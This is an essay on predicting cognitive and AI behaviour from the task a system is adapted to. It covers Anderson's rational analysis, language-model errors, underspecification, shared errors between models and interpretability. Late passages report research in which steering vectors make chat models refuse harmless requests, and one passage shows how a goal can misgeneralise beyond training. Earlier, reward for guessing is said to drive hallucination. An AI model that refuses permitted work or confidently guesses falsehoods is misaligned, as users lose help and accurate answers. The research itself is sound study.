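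Anderson's main example treats memory as something like a library's search system. The system cannot know which memory a person needs, so it has to work with the probability *P* that the person needs a particular one. Considering a memory that turns out to be useless has a cost *C₁*, and failing to retrieve a useful one has a cost *C₂*, which is usually much larger. The best policy is to consider memories in order of *P*, from the highest down, and to stop when

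*P·C₂ < (1 − P)·C₁*

If *C₂* is 19 times *C₁*, for example, the search should stop when *P* falls below 0.05.

The system can estimate *P* from how often the person has used the memory and from the cues now present. In terms of odds, and treating the cues as independent, the estimate is

*odds now = odds from past use × P(cue | needed) / P(cue | not needed)*

with one such ratio for each cue. Suppose past use alone gives a memory odds of 1 to 99. If someone then mentions a word that is ten times as likely to come up when the person needs that memory, the odds become 10 to 99. This raises *P* from 0.01 to about 0.09, which is enough to make the memory worth considering.

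To find the odds from past use directly, researchers would have to follow people around and record every fact they needed. Anderson used a model of library borrowing instead. In this model, books differ in popularity, each book's popularity declines with age, and people borrow a book at random moments at a rate that depends on its current popularity. For a book of age *t* that people have borrowed *n* times, the expected rate of borrowing works out as

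*r(t)·(n + v) / (R(t) + b)*

Here *v* and *b* describe how popularity varies across the collection, *r(t)* is the fraction of a book's original popularity that remains, and *R(t)* is the sum of that fraction over the book's time in the library. If *v* is 1, a book with nine past loans should have twice the demand of an equally old book with four.

Anderson assumes that the need for memories follows the same pattern, and that people recall a fact faster the more likely they are to need it. The analysis then predicts that response times fall with practice according to a power law (a straight line on logarithmic scales), as they do in experiments. It also predicts the course of forgetting. In Soar, a rival architecture, practice speeds up responses through a mechanism that merges several mental steps into one. Anderson accepts that such a mechanism may exist, but argues that the real explanation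 is in the outside world.

A better test comes from the "fan effect". The more facts people have learned about a lawyer, for example, the longer they take to recognise any one of them. Anderson had earlier explained this by a fixed amount of activation that spreads from the concept "lawyer" and divides among the facts. The rational account is that each of *n* facts is needed with a probability of only 1/*n*. In most experiments the two explanations predict the same thing. In an experiment published in 1976, however, Anderson tested some facts more often than others, which separated the number of facts from the probability of needing each one. He reports that recognition time depended on the probability, not the number. A statistic of the environment predicted behaviour better than a count of internal connections did, although a different internal theory, in which frequent use strengthens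 connections, might have predicted the same result.

The account of memory has weaknesses. It uses a library as a substitute for the environment in which people use their memories, and it assumes the link between need and speed. The sixth step also allows researchers to revise the goal or the environment until the predictions fit, so a good fit means little unless the revised version also predicts something new. Anderson and Lael Schooler later partly addressed these weaknesses by comparing how fast memories fade with how fast information in the world loses its usefulness.

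### Simon's objection

Anderson's colleague Simon responded in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* in 1992. Simon writes that the shape of a gelatin dessert depends on the mould, not on the properties of gelatin. If people were perfectly adaptable, psychologists could likewise study only the environment, without running experiments. He saw something of this view in Anderson's models, and thought economics, which had taken it furthest, also showed its limits.

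To calculate the best action, an observer needs to know the goals and the available choices. In 1976 Simon used the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements, given a list of foods and prices. That problem has one correct answer. In 1992 he asked what an expert cook in Singapore would serve for dinner. A book on optimal nutrition would not help, because the answer depends on what is in her refrigerator and which recipes she likes. People also have conflicting goals, such as speed and accuracy, and they invent new options. Designers before Newton could not use calculus and presumably reached different solutions from later designers.

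The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, has a clear goal and clear choices, yet people in identical circumstances use different strategies, which cannot all be optimal. Simon concludes that predictions depend at least as much on "side conditions", such as what people know and how much they can hold in memory, as on the assumption of optimality. An observer who knows the side conditions can usually predict the behaviour by assuming only that people look for a good enough answer.

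This objection is stronger against predictions of particular acts than against predictions of averages. Anderson's analysis predicts how recall speeds up with practice across many people and many facts, so it may not matter what any one person knows. The cook's knowledge matters more, because dinner is a single choice by one person. Simon himself notes that psychologists avoid much of the difficulty by testing college students, who know roughly the same things, on tasks that require little knowledge.

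Predictions from the task alone can fail even when the task is very simple. Simon describes an experiment in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 percent X and 30 percent O, and earn a reward for each correct guess. Always guessing X would earn the most, because it is right 70 percent of the time. Almost nobody does this. People guess X about 70 percent of the time, so they are right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their behaviour differs from what the goal and the environment predict, but it does so in a very regular way.

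### Building the limits into the optimum

One response to Simon is to calculate the best behaviour for a system with particular limits. Howes, Lewis and Vera propose this in *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints* (2009) because experimenters often cannot tell whether a pattern in behaviour comes from the mind's fixed structure or from a strategy people have chosen.

Their main example is an experiment in which people respond to two signals in quick succession. The second response slows down when the signals come close together. Some psychologists attribute this to a bottleneck that allows the mind to select only one response at a time. Others think people may deliberately delay the second response to avoid giving the two in the wrong order.

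Whether holding back is sensible depends on how steady a person's timing is. Suppose that each 10 milliseconds of delay costs one point and responding in the wrong order costs 100. Suppose too that the actual gap between responses varies around the intended gap with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The expected costs for three possible gaps are:

| Intended gap | Cost of delay | Chance of wrong order | Total expected cost |
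|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 5 | 16% | 21 |
| 100 ms | 10 | 2% | 12 |
| 150 ms | 15 | 0.1% | 15 |

The best of these gaps is 100 milliseconds. For a steadier person, with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, the best gap would be 50 milliseconds, and they would lose only about 7 points. Two people with the same task and goal should therefore behave differently, and an observer can predict the difference by measuring how variable each of them is.

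Howes and colleagues calibrate a model of each person's processing on part of the data, calculate the best strategy for that person, and test that strategy's predictions on the rest. They applied this method to four earlier experiments and report that it accounted quantitatively for individual response times as well as averages. The observer still derives the strategy from the task, but also needs some measurements of the person, whereas Anderson's method needs only minimal assumptions about computational limits.

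Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, goes further and treats departures from the optimum as a way to discover how the mind works. He takes the history of astronomy as his model. Astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the orbit of Uranus, found that the planet deviated from the predicted orbit, and inferred that Neptune existed. The deviation was informative because the prediction was nearly right and the theory limited the possible explanations for the remaining error. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that researchers should assume people make the best use of limited resources, then look for the limit that explains each discrepancy.

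He illustrates this with research on categories. Suppose someone sees various insects and wants to know which new ones will sting. The ideal method considers every possible way of grouping the insects already seen and weighs each by its probability. There are 52 ways to group five insects and 115,975 ways to group ten, so nobody could do this for long. Anderson proposed that people keep only the most probable grouping after each insect. Adam Sanborn and colleagues objected that this choice was arbitrary and tried approximations that keep different numbers of groupings, drawn at random according to their probabilities. Keeping 100 groupings came fairly close to the ideal, but keeping one matched people best.

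People who each keep one random grouping will make two characteristic errors. Their later judgments will depend on the order in which the insects appeared, and about 10 percent of them will choose a grouping that has a probability of 10 percent, although everyone should reject it. Experiments show both errors. Thomas Icard then asked whether keeping one grouping could be the best use of limited resources. In his simulations, keeping two groupings instead of one was worthwhile only if the penalty for the extra effort was less than 1 to 2 percent of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction.

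The second error resembles the guessing of Xs and Os, which suggests a difficulty for this method, since the size of a departure from the optimum can fit several internal mechanisms. Simon thought that people in the guessing experiment were looking for patterns in a sequence that had none. But someone who guessed at random, in the same proportions as the symbols, would have the same 58 percent success rate. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether people's guesses depend on the symbols they have just seen.

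Icard's estimate also depends on the assumption that people are optimal, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption. Fleig-Goldstein recognises this and says that the inferred costs should then improve predictions in other areas, but he leaves that step to future research.

### Predicting errors from next-word training

Language models allow a more direct test, because people know what task shaped them. They are trained mostly by *autoregression*, which means predicting the next word or part of a word in text, mainly from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ask what would be easy and hard for a system adapted to this task. They compare their approach with biologists' predictions about birds. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds each year and must find them again, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much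 less on stored seeds.

They predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

*P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output)·P(output)*

The last term is how common the output is in general. Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the correct decoding fits the input with a weight of 0.9 while a wrong one fits with a weight of 0.1. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common, it scores 0.1 × 20 = 2 against 0.9 for the correct one, so the model favours it. A model that had fully mastered the code would give the wrong decoding a weight of zero, so how common it was would not matter. The prediction therefore depends on one assumption about the model's internals, that it has learned the task imperfectly. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the model calculates these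 two quantities. This kind of account, which describes the problem a system solves, is usually called *computational-level analysis*, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this work as an example.

The experiments covered eleven tasks and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in their 2023 versions. One task was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. To vary how likely the answers were, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words for the least likely set. Some of the results for GPT-4 were:

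| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Likely answer: 51% | Unlikely answer: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely answer: 97% | Unlikely answer: 53% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Likely input: 21% | Unlikely input: 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |

GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. When asked to count a list of 29 letters, it answered 30, which occurs much more often in text than 29.

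These results support using the training task to predict which of two versions will be harder, but not how often the model will fail or what wrong answer it will give. The results also show why an observer has to distinguish the *training environment* from the *environment of use*. McCoy and colleagues describe a model doing mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". Someone who treated the sums as the model's task would have predicted 490.2. People have similar problems, such as a taste for fatty food that was useful when such food was scarce.

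### When training has more than one objective

Developers have changed how they train models since the cipher results in the table were produced. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, to solve problems through many intermediate steps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the experiments on a preview version of o1. The preview did much better overall than the earlier models, especially on rare variants of tasks, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely.

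The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared in o1, perhaps because it was too good at them for a difference to show. On harder versions, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. The difference also showed in how much text o1 produced while working. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100 percent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 percent, but needed far more text for the second-letter version.

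McCoy and colleagues consider this consistent with their approach, since o1 had adapted to reasoning and probably also to next-word prediction. That is plausible, but it makes the approach harder to refute. If successes can be attributed to the training in reasoning and failures to next-word prediction, almost any result will fit. A stronger prediction would specify in advance how much each kind of training should affect performance on each task.

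Some of these tests are too easy for newer models. In an experiment with six models, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that accuracy at counting letters rose from 80.3 percent without reasoning to 99.3 percent with high reasoning. The two Claude models made no errors at either setting. The experiment compared levels of reasoning, so it does not show whether models still do better when the correct answer is a likely one. To detect such an effect in a model that makes no errors, researchers would need harder tasks or a measure of effort like the one for o1.

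The training objective may also differ from the goal the network acquires. Suppose developers reward a robot for reaching the exit of a building, and in every training building the exit has a green sign. A robot that seeks exits and a robot that seeks green signs will earn the same reward. If a new building has the green sign over a cupboard instead, the two robots will go to different places. An observer who knows the reward can predict both robots' behaviour in training, but needs to know which goal each has acquired to predict where it will go in the new building.

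### Same task, different strategies

The same ambiguity occurs in *in-context learning*, in which a network picks up a pattern from the examples in its input without any change to its weights. Suppose we train a network to predict the tosses of two kinds of biased coin, one that lands heads 80 percent of the time and one that lands heads 20 percent of the time. The network could memorise the two kinds and use the tosses so far to identify which one it has been given. Or it could estimate the bias of any coin from the proportion of heads. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the two strategies give nearly the same probability for another head: 0.80 from memorising and 81/102, or 0.79, from a standard estimate. They differ on a new coin that has produced 60 heads in 100 tosses. The estimating strategy gives 0.60, but the memorising strategy still gives 0.80, because 60 heads are far more likely from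 the first kind of coin than from the second.

Someone who knows only the training coins can predict the network's answers for those coins but not for the new one. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) extend rational analysis to this problem by asking which strategy it would be rational for a network to learn. In their account, the strategy a network learns depends on a tradeoff between how well the strategy explains the training data and how complex it is. The prediction therefore includes a preference for simplicity, much as Howes and colleagues' predictions include a person's limits.

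A network's behaviour also depends on how long it has trained. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a task that a network could solve either from its input (in-context learning) or from information stored in its weights. In-context learning appeared and then faded with long training, and the network ended up with a strategy that combined the two. The strategies also helped each other develop. According to the study, a network's strategy may change later in training even if it seems stable, so a correct prediction may not hold at other stages of training.

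### Outside the training distribution

Networks whose training differs only by chance can also behave differently. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2019), R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They were almost equally accurate on new sentences similar to those in their training. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the subject and object change places. "The judge thanked the baker" does not imply "The baker thanked the judge", but a network that relies on shared words will judge that it does. Some copies got every such pair wrong, while others got more than half right.

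In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* and found it in several fields, including medical imaging. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. The mark-up firm has the same problem. No amount of data from before the tax could have distinguished it from a profit-maximiser, because its rule worked until the tax changed the conditions. These studies concern older and much smaller networks than those in use now, so the differences may be larger or smaller in current networks.

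Some failures outside the range of adaptation are more predictable. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) examines what language models can still do after researchers damage them, for example by adding random noise. Different random damage to the same model affected tasks in a very similar pattern, with a median agreement of 0.90. The pattern was also similar across models, with agreement between 0.83 and 0.91. Damaged models were more likely to still answer a question correctly if its answer was a common one. For a set of science questions, the median correlation between an answer's frequency and its survival was 0.38, and the correlation was positive in all eight cases. When the model only had to look up the answer in the prompt, the median correlation was only 0.08.

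A correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the variation between questions unexplained, and damaging a network is different from giving it an unfamiliar input. Still, the frequency of an answer is a fact about the outer environment, and it gives some indication of what a model will lose when it is damaged. The kind of damage may matter too. The study tested the prediction that removing late layers would affect tasks differently from adding noise. This was true of all three models in which the effect could be measured, but the test required at least five.

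## How is evidence for one claim taken as evidence for the other?

When researchers damage different language models, the models lose their abilities in much the same order. This does not by itself show that the models are alike inside, because part of the order reflects how common each answer is in text, which an observer can measure without examining a model's internals. Some published arguments also infer internal structure from behaviour, or the reverse, and they are sound only if a further premise connects the two.

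### From similar outputs to similar activations

Huh and colleagues expect the next generation of larger and better models to be even more alike internally than current models. As one reason, they write that models with similar outputs, for example because both perform well, also have similar internal activations. They credit this theoretical result to Balestriero and Baraniuk's *A Spline Theory of Deep Networks* (2018).

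The main theorem in that paper describes one network at a time. A spline is a function made of simple pieces joined together, and the pieces here are straight. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that many networks are splines if they use only certain common parts, such as weighted sums, units that replace negative numbers with zero, and steps that keep the largest of several values. The inputs fall into regions, and within each region the whole network reduces to

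*z(x) = A·x + b*

where the table *A* and the list *b* are the same for every input in the region. Each row of *A* works as a template for one label, since the label's score is the inner product of that row with the input, plus a constant.

The two networks for |*x*| with two and three hidden units are both splines of this kind and have the same outputs everywhere, but their activations differ. When *x* goes from 3 to 4, the activations move a distance of 1 in the two-unit network and √2 in the three-unit network. When *x* goes from −7 to −8, they move a distance of 1 in both. The two steps are therefore equally long in the two-unit network but not in the three-unit network, so even the geometry is different.

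Another result in the paper comes closer to what Huh and colleagues need. It concerns an idealised network whose templates can be set freely for each training input. All inputs have length 1, a limit *α* applies to the total squared size of the templates, and training finds the best solution. The template for the correct label is then a positive multiple of the input, and every other template is a negative multiple. With ten labels and *α* = 1, the multiples are about 0.95 and −0.11. Two such networks would have identical templates at the training inputs. But a template describes how the outputs respond to the input, and many different sets of hidden layers can produce the same template.

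Balestriero and Baraniuk compare the activation patterns of two pictures within a single network. Their measure counts how many units are on for one picture and off for the other. In the later layers, a picture's nearest neighbours by this measure came mainly from its own class, whatever their colours and shapes. This connects similar outputs with similar activations, but the paper's main text does not extend the connection to two separate networks.

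Roeder and colleagues' theorem would have been a better source, because it relates the outputs of two networks to their representations. However, it covers only the last hidden layer and requires exactly equal probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues have shown that nearly equal probabilities are not enough. Huh and colleagues also measured 78 vision models, so their expectation does not depend on the citation. The expectation may well be correct, but similar outputs are not enough to justify it.

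López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, extend the expectation to brains. They reason that if better models approach a common representation of the world, and brains have that representation too, then larger and more capable models should resemble brains more closely. They reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans. In 22, researchers presented the same material to people and to a model, fitted a linear map from the model's representations to the brain activity, and scored the model by how well the map predicted the scans.

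Several studies found that larger models scored higher on similarity to the brain, and López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports their hypothesis. Two studies in the review make this less certain. One compared trained models with untrained models of the same design and width, and found that controlling for width reduced or reversed the advantage of larger models. A wider representation gives the linear map more numbers to use, whatever the model has learned. In the other study, models that had learned from 100 million words scored nearly as high as possible, about the same as models that had learned from billions. Further gains in predicting text did not raise the models' measured similarity to the brain.

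### How much agreement follows from accuracy

High performance makes models' outputs similar regardless of their internal structure. Suppose two models each answer 95 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.25 percent, and if each picks a wrong option at random, they pick the same one a third of the time, so they agree on about 90.3 percent of all the questions.

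Any two models that each answer 95 percent of the questions correctly agree on at least 90 percent of them, whatever their internal structure and whether or not their errors are independent. Agreement is lowest when the models never miss the same question, because they then disagree on the 5 percent that one gets wrong and the 5 percent that the other gets wrong.

| Accuracy of each model | Both right | Total agreement if 1/3 of shared misses match | Total agreement if 60% match |
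|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| 70% | 49% | 52.0% | 54.4% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 90.3% | 90.4% |

In the third column, agreement climbs from 33 to 90 percent although the errors are independent throughout. Researchers who plotted agreement against accuracy for such models would find a steep trend and might mistake it for convergence. Total agreement is also a poor way to detect real similarity between accurate models, because at 95 percent accuracy, nearly doubling the share of matching wrong answers raises total agreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

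Wrong answers are more informative than right ones because the task does not require them. Similarly, a teacher who suspects copying compares the pupils' mistakes, because two good pupils will have the same right answers even without copying.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong. They took the answers from two leaderboards, which are public rankings based on standard questions. On Stanford's leaderboard, HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance.

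The other leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Agreement on wrong answers averaged 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent expected by chance. Every pair of models there agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 percent of the pairs on HELM.

More accurate models matched more often. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a pair of models contributes to the pair's score. On HELM, the regression predicts a score of about 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 0.74 if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

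Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with another measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure adjusts for accuracy, counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability a model gives each option. It can therefore detect when two models both gave substantial probability to the same wrong option, even if only one chose it. Both groups used answers that Hugging Face had published, so their results are not fully independent.

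Agreement between models is also informative when a task has many acceptable answers. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's responses do. These tasks have no answer key, so the resemblance can't be explained by the models all finding the one correct answer, or by errors in the key.

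### Architecture, questions or data?

Models could make the same errors without sharing representations. They might have similar architectures, the questions might mislead all of them in the same way, or they might have learned the same mistakes from the same text.

Architecture explains part of the agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models with the same base architecture matched 7.6 percentage points more often, and two from the same company 6.6 points more often. But the regression gives a match rate of about 40 percent for average models that share neither, more than three times the chance level. Architecture could also explain some of this remaining agreement, because nearly all current language models are transformers. The "different" architectures on a leaderboard are mostly variants of that one design, so the comparison cannot show how often models with really different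 designs would match.

Some pairs match so closely that they probably share more than a general design. When a vision model and a text model from Meta both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time, which Kim and colleagues attribute to one being based on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related.

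The questions may explain more of the average. Chance agreement is one in three only if the wrong options are equally attractive. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart. Among models that get it wrong, 75 percent might say Sydney, 15 percent Perth and 10 percent Hobart. Two such models would agree with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595. This is almost exactly the HELM average, and it requires no connection between the two models beyond Sydney being a tempting answer.

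*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 study, found that all 37 models it tested failed the same 160 questions from a set of more than 12,000. Each question had ten options. If the models had picked wrong options at random, the most common wrong choice would have been shared by about 23 percent of them, or eight or nine models. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. When agreement is this complete, researchers should check the question before looking for a cause inside the models.

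One possibility is that the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have faulty keys and that two good models give the true answer to all 20. The leaderboard marks these answers wrong. Each model also makes 30 real errors on the other 980 questions, independently of the other model, so its official accuracy is 95 percent. The models' real errors overlap on about one question. Almost all the questions that both models officially miss are therefore the faulty ones, and the models' "wrong" answers to the questions they both miss match about 97 percent of the time.

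Suppose instead that two weaker models each know the answers to half the questions, independently of each other, and guess among four options on the rest. They make so many real mistakes that the same faulty keys have little effect, and their wrong answers match only about 36 percent of the time. Faulty keys could therefore produce the trend Kim and colleagues found, in which more accurate models seem to share more errors. Kim and colleagues treat the keys as correct, so their figures may include this effect. Its size depends on how many keys are faulty, which researchers could estimate by asking experts to check the questions that strong models miss.

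Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar problem. They had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, and treated the difference between a model's rating and a human rating as the model's error. They acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. If the human rating for one résumé is too low, every model seems to rate it too high. If the human and the models all made independent errors of the same typical size, the calculated errors of any two models would have a correlation of 0.5, because both include the human's error. The regression gives 0.65 for an average pair from different companies, and errors in the human ratings could account for part of that.

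But misleading questions cannot be the whole explanation. All models on a leaderboard answer the same questions, so the questions alone would not make two models from one company match more often than two equally accurate models from different companies.

The effect of shared training data is harder to test. Large language models learn from much of the same public text, so they can all learn a mistake that many web pages repeat. The regressions use characteristics such as company, architecture, size and accuracy, which do not measure how much training text two models share. To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers could train models of several designs on different texts, put a particular false statement in only some of the texts, and see which models repeat it. Shared data would probably not be enough to make all errors alike. The 100 copies of BERT learned from the same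 examples, yet differed greatly in how often they misjudged sentences with the subject and object reversed.

If common text explains most shared errors, those errors support a version of predictive irrelevance. An observer who knew how often the text mentions Sydney could predict the mistake, but one who knew only the official task could not. The models would share a learned association but could store it in different ways.

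### From shared representations to behaviour

Huh and colleagues also reason from internal structure to behaviour when they discuss *hallucination*, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. If models are converging on an accurate model of reality, and scale drives this convergence, hallucinations should become rarer as models grow. They say this depends on future training data being diverse and losing little information about the world.

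This prediction depends mostly on the word "accurate", since two models can converge on the same mistake without either becoming more truthful. A fall in hallucinations would not be good evidence of convergence either, because hallucinations would fall just as much if every larger model knew more facts but stored them in its own way. Landau and Keren add that the measured similarity could mean only that learning from a lot of data leads models to organise information in similarly useful ways, whether or not these match the structure of reality.

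Models with the same accurate internal representation can behave differently, depending on what their training rewarded. Suppose a model's internal state correctly implies that its best answer to a question has a 30 percent chance of being right. If its training rewarded correct answers and gave nothing for "I don't know", it will do best to guess, and it will hallucinate a false answer to 70 percent of such questions. A second model with the same internal state, but trained with a penalty for wrong answers, would decline to answer.

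Huh and colleagues similarly predict that larger models will reflect the biases in their data more accurately and exaggerate them less. If 80 percent of the doctors in the training data are men, for example, a smaller model might describe 95 percent of doctors as men, and a larger one about 80 percent. The larger model is closer to the data, but the data may differ from the world, and a model that fits its data more closely will also reproduce their errors more closely.

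Kim and colleagues reason in the same direction, but more cautiously. They cite findings that researchers can translate embeddings between models and that activations are consistent at similar depths in different networks, and say these suggest a mechanistic explanation for the shared errors. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the finding that models share errors does not test it. Researchers could test it by computing neighbour scores for the same pairs of models and checking whether the scores help to predict matching wrong answers after controlling for accuracy, company and architecture. Even if they do, similar training data might have caused both the similar representations and the similar errors.

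### When internal structures differ

Differences in internal structure also do not show that the task fails to determine behaviour. Simon expected successful systems to differ inside, as the modular-addition networks do. Such differences count against the claim that internal structure is irrelevant to prediction only if they lead to different behaviour under the conditions to which the systems are adapted.

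Different behaviour does not prove different representations either. Huh and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues used stitching in 2021 to compare networks trained on labels with *self-supervised* networks, which learn from pictures without labels. The two kinds of network matched closely despite their different training objectives. This is a real case similar to the copied network with a reordered readout, whose hidden layers matched but whose outputs did not.

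The kinds of evidence therefore differ in which claim they support:

| Evidence | Predictive irrelevance | Representational convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Same right answers | Supports it, if an observer could work out the answers from the task | Almost no support, because accuracy alone produces agreement |
| Same wrong answers | Against prediction from the official task, but may support prediction from the training text | Some support, once misleading questions and shared data are ruled out |
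| Same neighbours | No direct bearing | Supports shared relations among inputs, but not equal distances |
| Successful stitching | Little bearing, because nobody has predicted the outputs from the task | Supports shared information that later layers can use |
| Behaviour forecast from the task | Direct support, within the conditions tested | No direct bearing |
| Different algorithms with equal behaviour | Compatible with it, and what Simon expected | Against it at the level of the algorithm, but not at every level |

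The entry for neighbours is based on the calibrated results of Gröger and colleagues. Most entries would change with the details of the experiment. For example, if the contravariance principle is right, equal behaviour on a very demanding set of tasks would be stronger evidence of shared internal structure than equal behaviour on an easy one.

### What could connect the two claims

Stitching gives the strongest reason to treat structure and function together. A neighbour score could be high because of a pattern that neither network uses, but a stitched network performs well only if the later layers can use what the earlier layers provide. Stitching therefore partly meets Landau and Keren's demand for evidence about what a representation does in the system.

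Huh and colleagues also describe experiments from 2022 in which Moschella and colleagues joined text models without training a connecting layer. They used the similarities between inputs to pass from one model's representations to the other's. This let one model's encoder for English text work with a decoder that another model had learned from French. There was no new layer that could have learned the task itself, so the success had to depend on what the two models already shared.

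Stitching still doesn't explain the original networks' errors. Researchers could learn more by recording the stitched network's wrong answers as well as its accuracy. If a network made from A's first layers and B's last layers repeats B's mistakes, those mistakes probably arise in B's later layers. If it repeats A's mistakes, they more likely come from the representation that A provides.

A strong bias towards simplicity would connect the claims more directly. An observer who knows that a correct counting machine is minimal can infer its structure from the task. If training reliably found the simplest way to compute a function, the same inference would work for neural networks, and Huh and colleagues could infer similar structure from similar outputs with much more confidence.

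The bias would have to be very reliable. Suppose each training run independently has a 0.9 probability of finding the simplest method. Two networks would then both find it 81 percent of the time. If the probability were 0.5, both would find it only 25 percent of the time, and any further agreement would depend on how many other methods were available. Researchers can estimate this probability by training many networks on one task and examining the methods they learn. In the modular-addition experiments, the learned method depended on the architecture, so to predict the method, an observer would have needed to know both the task and which methods each architecture makes simple.

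## What does the difference mean for interpretability?

Interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally. Some researchers look for features, and others look for *circuits*, groups of connected components that carry out part of a computation. Most of this work examines one model at a time, and developers replace their models often, so it matters whether a finding about one model also holds for later ones.

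Representational convergence would let findings about one model carry over to another, but only at the level at which the two agree. If two networks have the same features, a detector built for a feature in one could work in the other after a suitable translation. If they share only a general strategy, as the networks for modular addition may, a researcher would know what to look for in a new network but would still have to find it. A description of individual units would carry over only if the units match, which Yamins and Nayebi's theorems guarantee only for minimal networks on hard tasks.

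If predictive irrelevance holds, researchers can predict what a model will do within its range of adaptation without looking inside it, but they can learn little about its internal structure from its ordinary behaviour. For example, collecting more reports from the six-state counting machine would never show them that it keeps track of odd and even.

What a researcher should do depends on which claims hold for the models in question:

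| | The models share the relevant structure | The models do not share it |
|---|---|---|
| The task predicts behaviour | Forecast from the task. Study one model closely, and reuse the findings to explain or change the others. | Forecast from the task. Study a model's inside only where its workings matter, and start afresh with each model. |
| The task does not predict behaviour | Study one model closely, then check how each of the others uses the shared structure, especially in its readout. | Test and study every model separately, starting with those whose failures would cost most. |

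Researchers seldom know in advance which case they face. They can find out by writing down forecasts for untested inputs and by checking whether a finding from one model holds in another.

### Carrying a direction to another model

Many features seem to correspond to *directions*, which are lists of numbers the same length as the representation. Researchers can use a direction as a *probe*, a simple classifier, by computing its inner product with a representation and treating a high result as a sign that the feature is present. They can also use it for *steering*, by adding a multiple of it to the representation while the model runs. For example, chat models usually refuse harmful requests. Subtracting a model's average representation of harmless requests from its average for harmful ones gives a refusal direction, and adding this direction can make the model refuse harmless requests too,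 such as a request to recommend a film.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried directions among 11 chat models from five families, the largest about 70 times the size of the smallest. For each pair, they gave both models the same texts and used regression to find a linear map from one model's representations to the other's. They sent the direction through this map and compared it with the target model's own:

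*recovery = (effect of carried direction − effect of none) / (effect of own direction − effect of none)*

If a model refused no harmless requests without steering, 80 percent with its own direction and 40 percent with the carried one, the recovery would be 50 percent. The researchers also carried a correctness direction, which points from the representations of wrong answers towards those of right ones and helps to pick the best of several answers. The average recoveries, in percent, were:

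| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, science questions | Correctness, common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the direction works on | 102 | 88 | 98 |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 |
| School mathematics only | 2 | −66 | 15 |

A negative figure means the model's answers were worse with the carried direction than without it. Random directions recovered at most 1 percent of the refusal effect.

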